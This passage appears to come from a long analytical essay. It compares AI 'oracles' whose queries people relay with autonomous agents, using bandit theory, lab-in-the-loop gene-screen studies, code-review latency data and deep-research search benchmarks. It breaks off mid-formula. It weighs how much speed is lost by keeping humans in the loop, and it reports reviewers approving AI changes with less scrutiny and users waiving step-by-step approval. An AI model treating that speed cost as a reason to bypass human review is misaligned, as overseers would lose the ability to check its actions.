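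Most of the single-stage penalty comes from requiring certainty. Suppose the laboratory puts each sample into each pool with probability 1/s. The probability that a given pool contains a given healthy sample and no infected ones is about 1/(es), and a negative result then clears that sample. Slightly more than es ln t pools will clear nearly all the healthy samples in one round. This is about 1.88 s log₂ t, the same as the two-stage guarantee. *Group Testing* (2019), a survey, treats single-stage testing with a small chance of error as a fundamentally different problem from testing with none. So an oracle limited to one round may lose little if its users can tolerate an occasional mistake. All these figures assume that the tests are accurate and that the laboratory can mix any samples it likes without diluting an infection too much to detect.

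Clinical trials are similar, except that some patients receive the worse treatment while researchers learn which is better. Researchers call this a bandit problem. A program assigns T patients to treatments with unknown success rates, and its regret is the number of successes it loses compared with always giving the best treatment. In a batched bandit problem, the program receives results only at the end of each batch of patients.

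A rough calculation shows why a few batches are enough. After t patients, the program can detect differences in success rate larger than about 1/√t, so any treatment still in use is at most about that much worse than the best. If the next batch brings the total to t′ patients, it loses at most about t′/√t successes. If the batches are sized so that each loses about the same number of successes, a, the first can include a patients. The running total can then rise to a^(3/2) after the second batch, a^(7/4) after the third and a^(2 − 2^(1−B)) after B batches. Solving a^(2 − 2^(1−B)) = T gives a.

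| Batches | Approximate regret for 1,000,000 patients |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 1,250 |
| Unlimited | 1,000 |

These figures omit constants and logarithmic factors, so only the pattern is reliable. Each additional batch roughly halves the remaining gap in the exponent, so the number of batches needed to nearly match full adaptivity grows only as log log T. *Batched bandit problems* (2015), which focuses on trials with two treatments, gives this growth rate. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) proves it for any number of treatments, up to logarithmic factors.

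That guarantee covers the hardest case, in which the treatments are so similar that even a fully adaptive program loses many successes. If one treatment is clearly better, an adaptive program can do far better than the guarantee, and matching it takes more batches. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) gives a method for this setting with regret proportional to T^(1/B) log T for B batches. The factor T^(1/B) is the same root as in the search for a faulty version. When T is one million, it falls from 1,000 with two batches to 10 with six. A number of batches on the order of log T is enough to match full adaptivity up to a constant factor.

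The theory also assumes that success rates stay the same throughout the trial, that each batch's results all arrive before the next batch begins, and that batches can be as large as necessary. In the five-batch plan for a million patients, the fourth batch would have nearly 380,000. Few people run trials that large, but many could follow the pattern of small early batches and much larger later ones.

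A third group of results covers choices with diminishing returns. Suppose a brewer can install two sensors. Monitoring the large tank is worth $100, but each sensor put there has only a 50% chance of working, and a second working sensor adds nothing. A sensor on the small tank always works and is worth $25. If the brewer must place both sensors in advance, the best plan is worth $75 on average. A brewer who can check the first sensor before placing the second should start with the large tank. If that sensor works, the second goes on the small tank, for a total of $125. If it fails, the second also goes on the large tank, for an average of $50. This adaptive plan is worth $87.50 on average, 17% more.

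Mathematicians call such problems stochastic submodular maximisation, and the ratio between the best adaptive plan and the best fixed plan is the adaptivity gap. The gap is at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, if the brewer can install a fixed number of sensors, each sensor succeeds or fails independently of the others, and adding one never reduces the total value. Under these conditions, an oracle that names every item in one round can get at least 63% of what an agent gets, provided it finds the best fixed set. The bound depends on independence, so it doesn't apply to the search for a faulty version, where one result changes what the developers should expect from every other test.

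### Language models choosing genes over ten rounds

All of these results describe ideal methods. A language model could be given the outcomes of all its earlier queries and make no use of them. *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* found this with the models it tested, including Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini.

*Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues, March 2026), a study from the AI drug discovery company Owkin, reached a different conclusion. It used records of about 8,000 experiments, each of which had disabled one gene in human cells. Microscope images of the dyed cells had provided thousands of measurements, such as the brightness of the nucleus. For each of ten measurements, a language model had to find genes that changed it. The model chose 100 genes per round for ten rounds, so it could test about an eighth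 of the genes. The researchers ran each of eight conditions ten times per measurement, for a total of 800 runs.

The main comparison was between models that received the results and models that didn't. A model without feedback received a list of the genes it had already tried, but it had no results with which to change its plan, so its ten rounds were equivalent to one. The second model received each gene's p-value and whether it was a hit. A third also received data on what else had changed in the cells, and it kept a list of hypotheses that it could revise or abandon.

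| Method | Average hits per measurement |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 11.0 |
| Standard statistical optimiser | 19.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no feedback | 20.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, shuffled feedback | 18.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, feedback | 29.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, feedback with extra measurements and hypotheses | 31.4 |

The study's headline figure is a 53.4% increase in discoveries, but this appears to compare a model that had feedback, richer data and a better way of keeping notes with one that had no feedback. Feedback alone increased discoveries by about 44%, which is the better estimate of the gain from letting each query depend on the last. That gain varied between measurements, with hits rising from 17.0 to 43.1 on one but only from 12.8 to 14.3 on another.

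In the shuffled control, the researchers randomly reassigned the hits and misses among the genes in each batch, so the model received the same amount of text and the same number of hits but couldn't learn which genes had worked. The gain disappeared, and the model did slightly worse on average than with no feedback, though that difference was not statistically significant. On the hardest measurement it found about 40% fewer hits, because it pursued families of genes that had only seemed promising. A person relaying results to the model might do similar damage by mixing up the rows of a spreadsheet.

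The reasoning logs suggest that, given real feedback, the model followed one hit in a group of proteins that work together by testing the rest of the group. The software also listed the most common opening letters in the names of successful genes, which helped because related genes often have similar names. A simple program following those letters might have achieved part of the gain. The study's statistical optimiser, which judged similarity by known interactions between proteins, was a deliberately cautious comparison.

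The gain from feedback depended heavily on the model version. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, hits rose only from 20.1 to 21.8 with plain feedback, and the change was not significant. (The paper also gives this gain as 0.8.) About 45% of the genes Sonnet 4.5 proposed under feedback were not in the library, so the software replaced them with random ones. Most of the rejected genes were real and from plausible families, but the model had ignored the list of available choices. For Sonnet 4.6, only 9% of proposed genes were not in the library. This drop may explain much of the improvement, but the newer model may also reason better or know more biology, and the study can't separate these causes.

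The study's software looked up each result in existing data instead of running new experiments, so feedback was instant and the same gene always gave the same result. The model may also have read papers about these data during training, although that would help it with or without feedback. According to Owkin's *Towards AI Scientists that learn from the lab* (2026), the most important open question is whether the advantage survives in live experiments. However, a laboratory could realistically pass results back to the model for ten rounds, so the design doesn't require an agent that runs the experiments itself.

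A larger dataset showed a much smaller effect. *Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2026), a study from the biotechnology company Genentech, also replayed old experiments. It used 20 screens in which researchers had disturbed genes across the genome with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The models again chose 100 genes in each of ten rounds. With feedback, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 4.71 times as many hits as random choice would, compared with 4.38 times without it. GLM-5.1 found 4.00 times as many with feedback and 3.65 times without. Feedback therefore increased hits by 8–10%, so the models' choices depended mostly on prior knowledge of biology.

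Edwards and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, AssayFormer, on 1,349 earlier screens, and rewarded it for finding hits that it would have missed without feedback. In one screen, the first 300 genes tested included 24 hits. AssayFormer's next 100 choices, in the fourth round, included 11 hits, compared with 7 when the researchers hid the earlier results. It scored 4.83 overall and gained considerably more from feedback than the language models did. The best system used a language model for the first three rounds, when there were few results to learn from, and AssayFormer for the other seven. It scored 5.67 and found 27.7% of all hits after testing about 5% of the genes. Most of the benefit of adaptivity in this task therefore depended on training a system to use feedback, and more rounds with the same language model would probably have helped much less.

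The weakness may lie in how language models treat new results. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five frontier models on seven sets of existing data, including protein design and chemical reactions. No configuration decisively beat the average statistical method across all seven. The models overreacted to new results, and their beliefs moved most after the first batch. The direction of these changes was predictable, which shouldn't happen with a rational forecaster, because someone who expects their estimate to rise should raise it straight away. These measurements are indirect, however, because the study used another language model to infer the beliefs from the models' written reasoning.

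The models also explored too little. They mentioned exploring in 92% of their reasoning logs but mostly proposed experiments similar to those they had already tested. Giving them a statistical tool that estimated each option's uncertainty helped only partly. When Akke and colleagues removed the history of earlier experiments from the prompt, the models began exploring again.

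## How much time a human relay adds

Given enough time, a recommending oracle can complete as many rounds as an agent. How much longer it needs depends on how much time a person adds to each round, relative to the time the round would take anyway.

### The speed-up formula

Let c be the time the AI takes to choose a query and e the time the experiment takes to run. Let h be the relay latency, which is the time a human adds to each round by reading, approving, executing and reporting. An agent's round lasts c + e and an oracle's lasts c + e + h, so removing the relay makes the loop faster by a factor of

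S = (c + e + h) / (c + e) = 1 + h / (c + e).

The table applies this to four invented cases, ignoring computing time.

| Experiment | Time it takes | Relay latency | Speed-up without the relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 2 seconds | 5 minutes | 151 times |
| Program run | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 4 times |
| Cell assay | 7 days | 1 day | 1.14 times |
| Clinical trial | 2 years | 1 week | 1.01 times |

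The human relay takes about 2,000 times as long for the trial as for the search, but it adds the least time proportionally because the trial itself is so slow.

The formula is a case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing for how much a whole process speeds up when one part gets faster. If that part takes a fraction p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. Removing the relay means setting p = h/(c + e + h) and letting s go to infinity, which gives S.

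Gwern applies the law to high-frequency trading. He writes that if a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, the trading program can never run more than twice as fast as it does now. This limit applies to speeding up everything except the human. Removing the human would also double the speed, but only because the human and the rest of the process each take half the time. For the cell assay, an instant assay would make the oracle's loop eight times as fast, whereas removing the person would speed it up by only 14%.

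Some human delays would hold up an agent too. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, points out that legal agreements between universities and approvals for access to protected genomic data take many months. These delays count toward e, so they make the relay a smaller share of the total time. If a laboratory waits six months for data, an extra day for someone to read the request adds about half a percent.

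### From time to rounds

In 30 days, a laboratory can run four rounds of the 7-day assay without the relay but only three with it, because the relay makes each round 14% longer. If the assay works like the test for a faulty version in the earlier search among a million candidates, the search takes 124 assays over four rounds and 297, more than twice as many, over three.

A 30-day deadline happens to put the oracle at a disadvantage, though. With 32 days, both systems complete four rounds and need the same number of assays. With 35, the agent has time for a fifth round and again needs fewer assays than the oracle.

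An oracle can also be fast enough for a task even when an agent is much faster. With the 5-minute relay, a web search takes 302 seconds per round, so an oracle gets only eleven rounds in an hour, while an agent could run 1,800. But if each search worked like the test for a faulty version, the oracle could find the right candidate among a million in eleven rounds, using 29 searches and taking about 55 minutes. The agent would need 20 searches and 40 seconds. This assumes that the person can run two or three searches at once without taking longer.

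Users may also care more about the total delay, which is n × h over n rounds, than about the ratio. Someone who needs a single search loses five minutes, which seldom matters. But adding a week to a trial of an effective drug means patients get it a week later, even though the trial takes only 1% longer.

### Choosing the next query before the last result arrives

Running experiments in parallel reduces the delay that the relay adds per experiment. If a technician can report 31 assays in the day it would take to report one, the delay per assay is small. A laboratory can also stagger its experiments, starting new ones while people are still reading earlier results. This keeps the equipment busy, but the AI has to choose each experiment using slightly older information.

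The theory of bandit problems, such as assigning patients to treatments, measures the effect of delay as extra regret, or lost successes. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (2013) adapts a standard family of bandit methods to results that arrive late. These methods make an optimistic estimate for each treatment and choose the treatment with the highest estimate. The regret guarantee stays the same except for an added penalty that depends on the delays.

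When success rates are fixed, the best-known guarantee, as *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) gives it, is on the order of

Σ log(T)/Δᵢ + Kσ.

Here T is the number of patients, K the number of treatments and Δᵢ the amount by which treatment i falls short of the best. The sum covers the inferior treatments and is the loss expected from learning even without delay. The delay enters only through σ, the largest number of results outstanding at once. Suppose a trial of two treatments enrols one patient a day, each result takes 30 days, and the relay adds a week. Then Kσ rises from 60 to 74. Ignoring constant factors, the relay reduces the number of successes by at most about 14, whether the trial enrols 1,000 patients or 100,000.

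The penalty is larger if success rates can change over time in any way, which theorists call the adversarial case because an opponent might be choosing the changes. The delay term is then about √D, where D is the sum of all the delays. With 10,000 patients, the same extra week raises this term from about 548 to 608. With a million patients, the increase is ten times as large.

Similar results hold when the program chooses from more than a short list of options. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (2026) covers options described by a set of features, such as the ingredients of a mixture. The added regret is on the order of the longest average delay for any option, regardless of the number of features. *Lipschitz Bandits with Arbitrary Feedback Delays* (2026) covers options that vary smoothly, such as doses, and the penalty is about √D in the adversarial case. But to achieve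 the best guarantee, the program has to know the total delay in advance, which few people could promise.

The result for features also assumes that the delay doesn't depend on the outcome. A technician who reports successes the same afternoon but spends a week rechecking failures would break that assumption, and for a while the program's data would contain too high a share of successes.

All these guarantees are most useful when there are many more queries than outstanding results. They help little in a laboratory that runs four assays in a month. They also help little with the search for a faulty version, because starting a test before the last result arrives just makes the current round larger.

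### Nights, weekends and long queues

A human relay also adds delay outside working hours. If someone reads results only from 9 to 5, Monday to Friday, a result that arrives at a random time waits about 15 hours on average before that person is at work, mostly because of weekends. With the 10-minute program, a person with a 30-minute relay completes 60 rounds in a 40-hour week. An agent that runs day and night completes 1,008, so it is about 17 times as fast, compared with 4 times if the person were always available.

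Slow experiments can run while nobody is in the lab. A 16-hour assay started at 5 p.m. is ready at 9 the next morning, and a 7-day assay started on a Monday morning ends the following Monday morning.

The number of loops that one person serves can matter more than any of this. The one-day relay for the cell assay may contain only an hour of work, with the rest spent waiting for someone to get round to it. Suppose a laboratory runs 100 of these assays side by side, each in its own loop. Agents would complete 100 rounds a week. With a one-day relay, the laboratory could complete 87.5, but that would take 87.5 hours of human work, and one person works 40 hours a week. The laboratory would therefore complete 40 rounds a week, and removing the relay would make it 2.5 times as fast. If it hired two more people, the speedup from removing the relay would fall back towards 1.14 times.

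Waits grow long well before a person runs out of hours. *Queue & AI* (2026) models an organisation as a single queue for human attention. If tasks arrive at random, the average wait before someone starts on a task is

ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + v²)/2 × τ,

where τ is the average time a task takes, ρ is the share of the person's capacity that the tasks use up, and v is the standard deviation of the task time divided by its average. With 10-minute tasks and v = 1, the average wait is 10 minutes when the person is busy half the time, 90 minutes at 90% and over three hours at 95%.

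Because of the middle factor, an AI can reduce people's work and still lengthen the average wait. Suppose 4.8 tasks arrive per hour and each takes exactly 10 minutes. The average wait is 20 minutes. An AI then prepares the tasks so that 90% take only 2 minutes to check, but the other 10% go wrong and take 72 minutes to fix. The average task now takes 9 minutes, but the average wait rises to about 75 minutes because other tasks have to wait while a difficult one is fixed.

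A long wait can make the answer useless. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, notes that referring an action to a human is too slow if the wait is longer than the time in which the action can still be undone. An oracle's requests can also expire. If it requests a 4 a.m. temperature reading at midnight and the brewer doesn't see the request until 9, the brewer has to wait until the next night to take one.

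One response is to send fewer requests through people. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) models work in which a fixed fraction of decisions is new to the AI and needs human judgment. In this model, a better AI reduces the human effort per task, but the effort still grows in proportion to the size of the work unless that fraction is zero. Even a small fraction can take up most of the time. If software ran nine out of ten web searches by itself and a person relayed the tenth, the average relay time per search would fall from 300 seconds to 30, but removing the relay entirely would still make the loop 16 times as fast. Such a system is already an agent for most of its searches.

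*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a method that is meant to reduce the time experts spend on bad candidate solutions in scientific discovery, where most candidates are wrong but discarding a right one may lose an important result. The method separates proposing a possible error from validating it.

### Measured waits in software

The best recent measurements of human delay come from code review, because software teams log nearly every step of their work. A developer or an AI submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to a program, and someone approves or rejects it. These measurements are only a rough guide to the delay a human relay adds, because they cover approval but not the work of carrying out an experiment.

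Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, measured how long pull requests took to merge on the code-hosting site GitHub. The median for agent-written pull requests rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to 2–3 hours by early 2026. The median for human-written ones rose from about 5 hours to 8. Over the same period, the share of merged agent pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over half to about 12%, so the early 20-minute median partly reflected the lack of human review. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) raises similar doubts about its own finding that pull requests from OpenAI's Codex got through review ten times faster than human ones.

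*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows the pressure on reviewers more clearly, within a single company. It followed 802 developers at a software firm whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The slowest tenth of merged pull requests came to take at least 66 hours from first draft to merge. For merged pull requests that received a written comment from a human, this threshold rose from 63 hours before the surge to a peak near 114, and was still around 73 in 2026.

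These totals include the time spent writing the code, but writing doesn't explain the slowdown. Among similar changes by the same author, those AI wrote took slightly less time to draft but about 20% longer to get from first human review to a decision. The share of developer activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%, but the company coped mainly by having people carefully review fewer changes. The share of changes with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%, and it is unclear how much scrutiny the approvals without comments involved.

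People who produce a lot of code seem to get less of it reviewed by others. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author had reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. For contributors the paper classes as "fleet operators", the rate dropped below 30%. AI can't explain the whole difference, because their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use.

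Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports the same bottleneck inside the company. The typical engineer there was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and human review had begun to limit the pace. The newsletter Latent Space quotes Anthropic's figure that the median turn in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, lasts about 45 seconds. If the user then takes five minutes to respond, the loop runs at about an eighth of the speed it would without the wait. Users evidently notice the delay, since new users let the agent proceed without step-by-step approval about 20% of the time and experienced ones more than 50%.

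### What happens when experiments get faster

Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, compare fields by how quickly and cheaply they can test an idea. In mathematics and program search, checking a candidate solution costs almost nothing and often happens as soon as the AI produces it. Methods that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have improved bounds on problems that had been open for decades. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and gives only a partial answer. They envision scientists choosing which experiments to pursue while AI keeps checking the hypotheses against the results. At present speeds, that arrangement would add little time to biomedical research.

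In mathematics, an oracle can run its own checks, which avoids the hopeless delay of having a person relay each one. According to *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026), compilers and formal proof assistants return reliable feedback in seconds, and an oracle can have such a program built in, much as AlphaGo had a simulated board. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) credits automatic proof checking with removing a critical bottleneck in mathematics. A system that checks a million proofs internally is still an oracle if it only shows people the one it selects. The relay adds substantial delay only where tests are fast and take place in the outside world, as with web searches or experiments on live computer systems.

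Biology could move into that category. If the 7-day assay took one day and the relay still took another, removing the relay would double the speed. With a one-hour assay, removing it would make the loop 25 times as fast. Gwern expects the gain from replacing the human to increase as the AI gets better, but a faster AI reduces only c, which is already negligible next to a week-long assay. In biology, the pressure to remove people will come mainly from shorter experiments, including those that robot laboratories make possible. That pressure will come later for clinical trials, because a week's relay would add only about 2% even if better recruitment cut the two-year trial to one year.

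Faster experiments also weaken one of the best reasons for keeping a person in the loop, which is that rejecting bad ideas can save time. Suppose a fraction w of the AI's proposals is worthless, a person spots all of them, each decision takes the full relay time h, and each experiment takes time e. Ignoring computing time, an agent needs e/(1 − w) per useful result and an oracle needs e + h/(1 − w), so the oracle is faster when w exceeds h/e. For the 7-day assay with a one-day relay, the person saves time if more than one proposal in seven is worthless. For the two-year trial, about one in a hundred is enough. If the assay took only a day, the person could never save time this way.

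## Why web research needs many searches in sequence

When a person has to run web searches for an AI, the added delay hardly matters if one search is enough. But developers now build systems that run dozens or even hundreds of searches to answer one question. Experiments on these systems give some idea of how many of those searches have to run one after another.

### How a deep-research agent works

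A deep-research agent is an AI system that runs many web searches in sequence to answer one question. *Deep Research of Deep Research* (Yu, 2026) describes the usual loop. Software passes the question to a language model, which writes a request to use a tool such as a search engine. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the text so far and calls the model again. The loop repeats until the model gives an answer or reaches a limit.

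Suppose a historian asks where the architect of a demolished brewery went to school, and no web page mentions both the brewery and the school. The agent searches for the brewery and finds an article that names the architect as John Hale. It then searches for Hale's education, but the results describe two architects with that name, so it has to look up their buildings to find out which one designed the brewery. It can stop once a biography matches. The agent could not have written the second query at the start, because it didn't know the architect's name. It had no reason to write the third until it found two John Hales.

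Single-shot retrieval would search once for the whole question and answer from the results, which would probably all be about the brewery. A system that plans several searches in advance and runs them in parallel would have to guess who the architect was. If 200 architects worked in the region at the time, it would need 200 searches to cover them all. But if the historian only wants to know which of two breweries opened first, the system can write both queries at the start and lose nothing by running them together.

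The language model in this loop only outputs text. If a person ran the searches in place of the software, the agent would become a recommending oracle with no change to the model. The training format in *MiroThinker* (MiroMind Team, 2025) suits this arrangement, because in the first stage the model learned from recorded research sessions in which search results appeared as messages from the user. However, the finished system can make up to 600 tool calls on one question, and few people would want to type in that many results.

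### How much a single search misses

Older collections of multi-step questions, such as HotpotQA, draw on Wikipedia, which language models have largely seen in training. Many recent experiments instead use BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), people wrote the questions and confirmed that ChatGPT, with or without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research could not solve them. Results on BrowseComp therefore show how much searching hard questions need, which is much more than most questions people put to a search engine need.

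*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pairs 830 of these questions with a fixed library of about 100,000 documents. Human annotators verified which documents contain the evidence needed for each question, about six on average, so the researchers could measure how much of that evidence a search finds. The table compares one search, using the complete question as the query, with a sequence of searches by GPT-5.

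| Search engine | One search, top 5 results | One search, top 100 results | GPT-5, searching in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, which matches keywords | 1.2% | 4.7% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which matches meaning | 14.5% | 47.7% | 79.0% |

GPT-5 averaged 22 or 23 searches per question and received five documents from each, so it saw at most about 116 documents. This is close to the 100 documents in the middle column, so GPT-5 did not find more evidence simply by looking at more documents. However, some of its advantage must come from writing better queries. A long question full of clues is a poor query for a keyword search, and a model could have split it into twenty short queries and run them all at once. Chen, Ma and colleagues did not test this.

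Finding the documents is most of the difficulty. GPT-4.1 answered 35% of the questions when it ran its own searches with the better search engine, but 93% when the researchers gave it all the evidence. A fixed-data oracle can therefore do very well on these questions if somebody has already collected the right pages for it.

### Accuracy with more rounds

The most useful experiment for comparing an oracle with an agent varies both the number of rounds and the number of searches per round. *W&D* (Lin, Liew et al., 2026) tested GPT-5, at its medium reasoning setting, on the first 100 BrowseComp questions. In each round, the model made a set number of calls, each to search the web or extract information from a page. When it reached the round limit, it had to answer. Without tools, it got 8% right.

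| Limit on rounds | One call per round | Three calls per round | Eight calls per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 48% | 56% |
| 25 | 55% | 68% | 67% |
| 50 | 60% | 66% | 65% |
| 100 | 66% | 68% | 63% |
| 150 | 70% | 73% | not tested |
| 300 | 67% | not tested | not tested |

With only 100 questions, each score has a standard error of about five percentage points, so small differences between scores mean little. But the rise from 44% to 66% in the first column is large. With three calls per round, nearly all of the improvement occurs by the 25-round limit.

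*IterResearch* (Chen, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) tested a much wider range of limits on 200 BrowseComp questions, using a smaller model that the team had trained for research. Accuracy rose from 5.5% with a limit of two rounds to 50.1% with a limit of 2,048, and rose fastest between 16 and 128. (The abstract gives the change as 3.5% to 42.5%.) Even with the highest limit, the system used only about 80 rounds on average, because it usually stopped on its own long before reaching the limit.

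Some models stop too soon to benefit from a higher limit on tool use. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) allowed Gemini 2.5 Pro 10, 30 or 100 uses of each tool per BrowseComp question. Accuracy was 10.3%, 10.5% and 12.6%, respectively. The average number of searches rose from about 8 with a limit of 10 to about 14 with a limit of 30, but hardly changed with a limit of 100, because the model settled on an answer or gave up first. When the software displayed how many uses remained, the model scored 12.8% with a limit of 10. This cost 6.8 cents per question, compared with 9.9 cents with a limit of 100 and no display.

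Training can also make a system search for longer. The MiroMind Team found that reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers led its model to make many more calls and raised accuracy by 8–10 points on average. In *DeepDive* (2025), a model trained this way clearly beat an earlier version of itself when both could make at least 16 calls. But the training may also have taught these models to write better queries or read results more carefully, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the extra rounds.

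### More rounds or just more searches

A run with more rounds usually also uses more searches and more computing. Three of Lin and colleagues' tests used nearly the same number of calls, so we can compare different ways of dividing the calls among rounds. The call counts in this table are approximate because each is the average number of rounds multiplied by the calls per round.

| Calls per round | Average rounds | Total calls | Accuracy |
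|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.7 | 46 | 66% |
| 3 | 16.0 | 48 | 68% |
| 5 | 9.1 | 46 | 53% |

Cutting the number of rounds from 46 to 16 did not measurably lower the score. Cutting it to nine seems to have lowered the score by about 15 points, although part of that loss may be because the model also had fewer chances to think between searches. Extra searches did not make up for the missing rounds. With eight calls per round and a limit of ten rounds, the model made about 80 calls but scored only 56%. These questions therefore seem to need more than ten rounds, but far fewer than one per search.

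Easier questions need fewer searches in sequence. In *CHART*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small open model on the same data. One could make only one search per round, and the other could make up to five. On 150 test questions, the first averaged 10.9 searches in 10.9 rounds and scored 47.3%. The second averaged 10.5 searches in 2.5 rounds and scored 51.3%. The difference in scores is only six questions in a single run, so it doesn't show that searching in parallel is more accurate. But the similar scores suggest that about three-quarters of the first model's rounds were unnecessary.

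The sequential copy did no better than the parallel one, even though it used more computing. This kind of agent rereads the whole history each time it is called, so over a full run the sequential copy read about 67,000 tokens (pieces of text), compared with 26,500 for the parallel one.

Comparing results from calls in the same round can also expose errors. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, a web tool failed to read a document about university tuition, and the small model that summarises pages for the agent made up a figure. The agent accepted the figure when it made one call per round. When it made several, it received conflicting made-up figures, so it searched again and found the correct figure.

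Parallel search works less well when each query depends on an earlier answer, as with the brewery's architect. *ParallelSearch* (2025) tested questions of this kind separately. Instructing an existing search model to run its queries in parallel brought no improvement and often reduced accuracy. A model trained to recognize which questions it could split up did better.

Long reports are easier to split up in advance, because an agent can research a topic's history and economics at the same time. *Deep Researcher with Sequential Plan Reflection and Candidates Crossover* (2026) argues for revising the plan as results arrive, and its system beat several commercial ones on a benchmark of research reports. The result is weak evidence about how much the revisions contributed, because the systems also differ in many other ways.

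### Where more searching stops helping

Allowing more rounds eventually stops improving accuracy. In Lin and colleagues' tests with one call per round, raising the limit from 150 to 300 rounds made no clear difference. With five calls per round, accuracy was 65% at a limit of 25 rounds and 60% at a limit of 100, although the drop could be due to chance.

One problem is repetition. The MiroMind Team reports that its model learned to make extra calls, some of which added little or nothing. Zhang and colleagues explicitly instructed one of their systems to stop rephrasing a query after two failed searches in a row.

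Another is an early mistake. An agent that settles on the wrong John Hale can spend twenty searches researching his life. *TreeSeeker* (2026) calls this premature commitment and warns that an agent following a single path may keep building on weak evidence. The system in *Explore Before Committing* (2026) divides its searches among several hypotheses and can abandon one when it finds a contradiction. For the historian, it would research both architects until it found that one of them had not designed the brewery.

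Long runs also fill up the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Chen, Qiao and colleagues had their system rewrite a short report after each round and discard the older search results. This system scored 37% on BrowseComp, while a version trained on the same data that kept everything scored 25%, despite having a larger context window. MiroThinker takes a simpler approach and keeps only the results of its five most recent calls, along with its earlier reasoning.

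In *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025), runs with more than 40 rounds of tool calls succeeded only 17.5% of the time. Hard questions take longer, so these runs were probably on the hardest ones, and the low rate doesn't show that searching for longer causes failure. *DeepDive* offers a better comparison because it ran the same model several times on each question. Choosing the answer that had taken the fewest calls worked better than choosing the most common answer. So even on the same question, a long run can be a sign that the agent has gone wrong.

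Scores on these benchmarks may also overstate what searching achieves, because an agent that searches for long enough may find any answers that someone has posted online. For this reason, the MiroMind Team blocked its system from Hugging Face, a site where people share datasets. The fixed library in BrowseComp-Plus prevents an agent from looking up the answers on the live web, but not from drawing on pages in its training data.

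### What a human relay would cost

No person ran the searches in these experiments, so any figure for the human's time is an assumption. Suppose a person takes four minutes per round to notice the AI's request, read it and get started, plus one minute to run each call and paste in the result. A round with one search then takes five minutes, as in the earlier example of a relayed web search.

| Measured run | Rounds | Calls | Human time |
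|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, up to five searches per round | 2.5 | 10.5 | 21 minutes |
| Zhang and colleagues, one search per round | 10.9 | 10.9 | 55 minutes |
| Lin and colleagues, three calls per round | 16.0 | 48 | 1.9 hours |
| Lin and colleagues, one call per round | 45.7 | 46 | 3.8 hours |
| Chen, Qiao and colleagues, limit of 2,048 rounds | 80.1 | about 80 | 6.7 hours |

The last row assumes one call per round. The table leaves out the AI's own time, which was about 25 minutes per question for GPT-5 with one call per round, or about 33 seconds a round. With that time included, the agent would be ten times as fast as the oracle by the speed-up formula, rather than 151 times as fast. The agent's run cost about $1 in computing and search fees, whereas 3.8 hours of human work at $20 an hour would cost $76.

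Grouping the searches halves the human time without any clear loss of accuracy, at least with GPT-5 on these questions. The saving would be small if most of the time went on running each search and copying the results, because 48 searches would then take about as long in 16 rounds as in 48.

A person could also run a program instead of typing in each query. In *BrowseMaster* (2025), one part plans the research and another carries it out, making about 12 tool calls on average per task from the planner. Running such a program for an oracle would save a person a lot of typing, but they would see much less of what the program was searching for.

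If the human's time is limited, accuracy falls too. *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search* (2026) allows most of its agents up to 100 model calls and one hour per question. If each relay took five minutes and the oracle asked for one search at a time, an oracle using GPT-5 would complete only about ten rounds in that hour. In Lin and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 scored 44% with a limit of ten rounds, while the agent with a limit of 100 scored 66% in less than half an hour. Asking for three calls at a time wouldn't help much. Each round would then take seven minutes, so the oracle would complete about eight, and GPT-5 scored only 48% even with nine rounds of three calls.

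## What is lost and added when people relay results

A person who runs a web search for an AI can paste in exactly what came back, but a person who runs an experiment has to turn written instructions into actions, then record what happened in words or numbers. Either step can lose information, though the person may also notice something the AI didn't ask about.

### The data-processing inequality

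As before, θ is the unknown cause of the stalled fermentation. Let y be the full observation and z the brewer's report of it. If the brewer bases the report on y alone, then

I(θ; z) ≤ I(θ; y),

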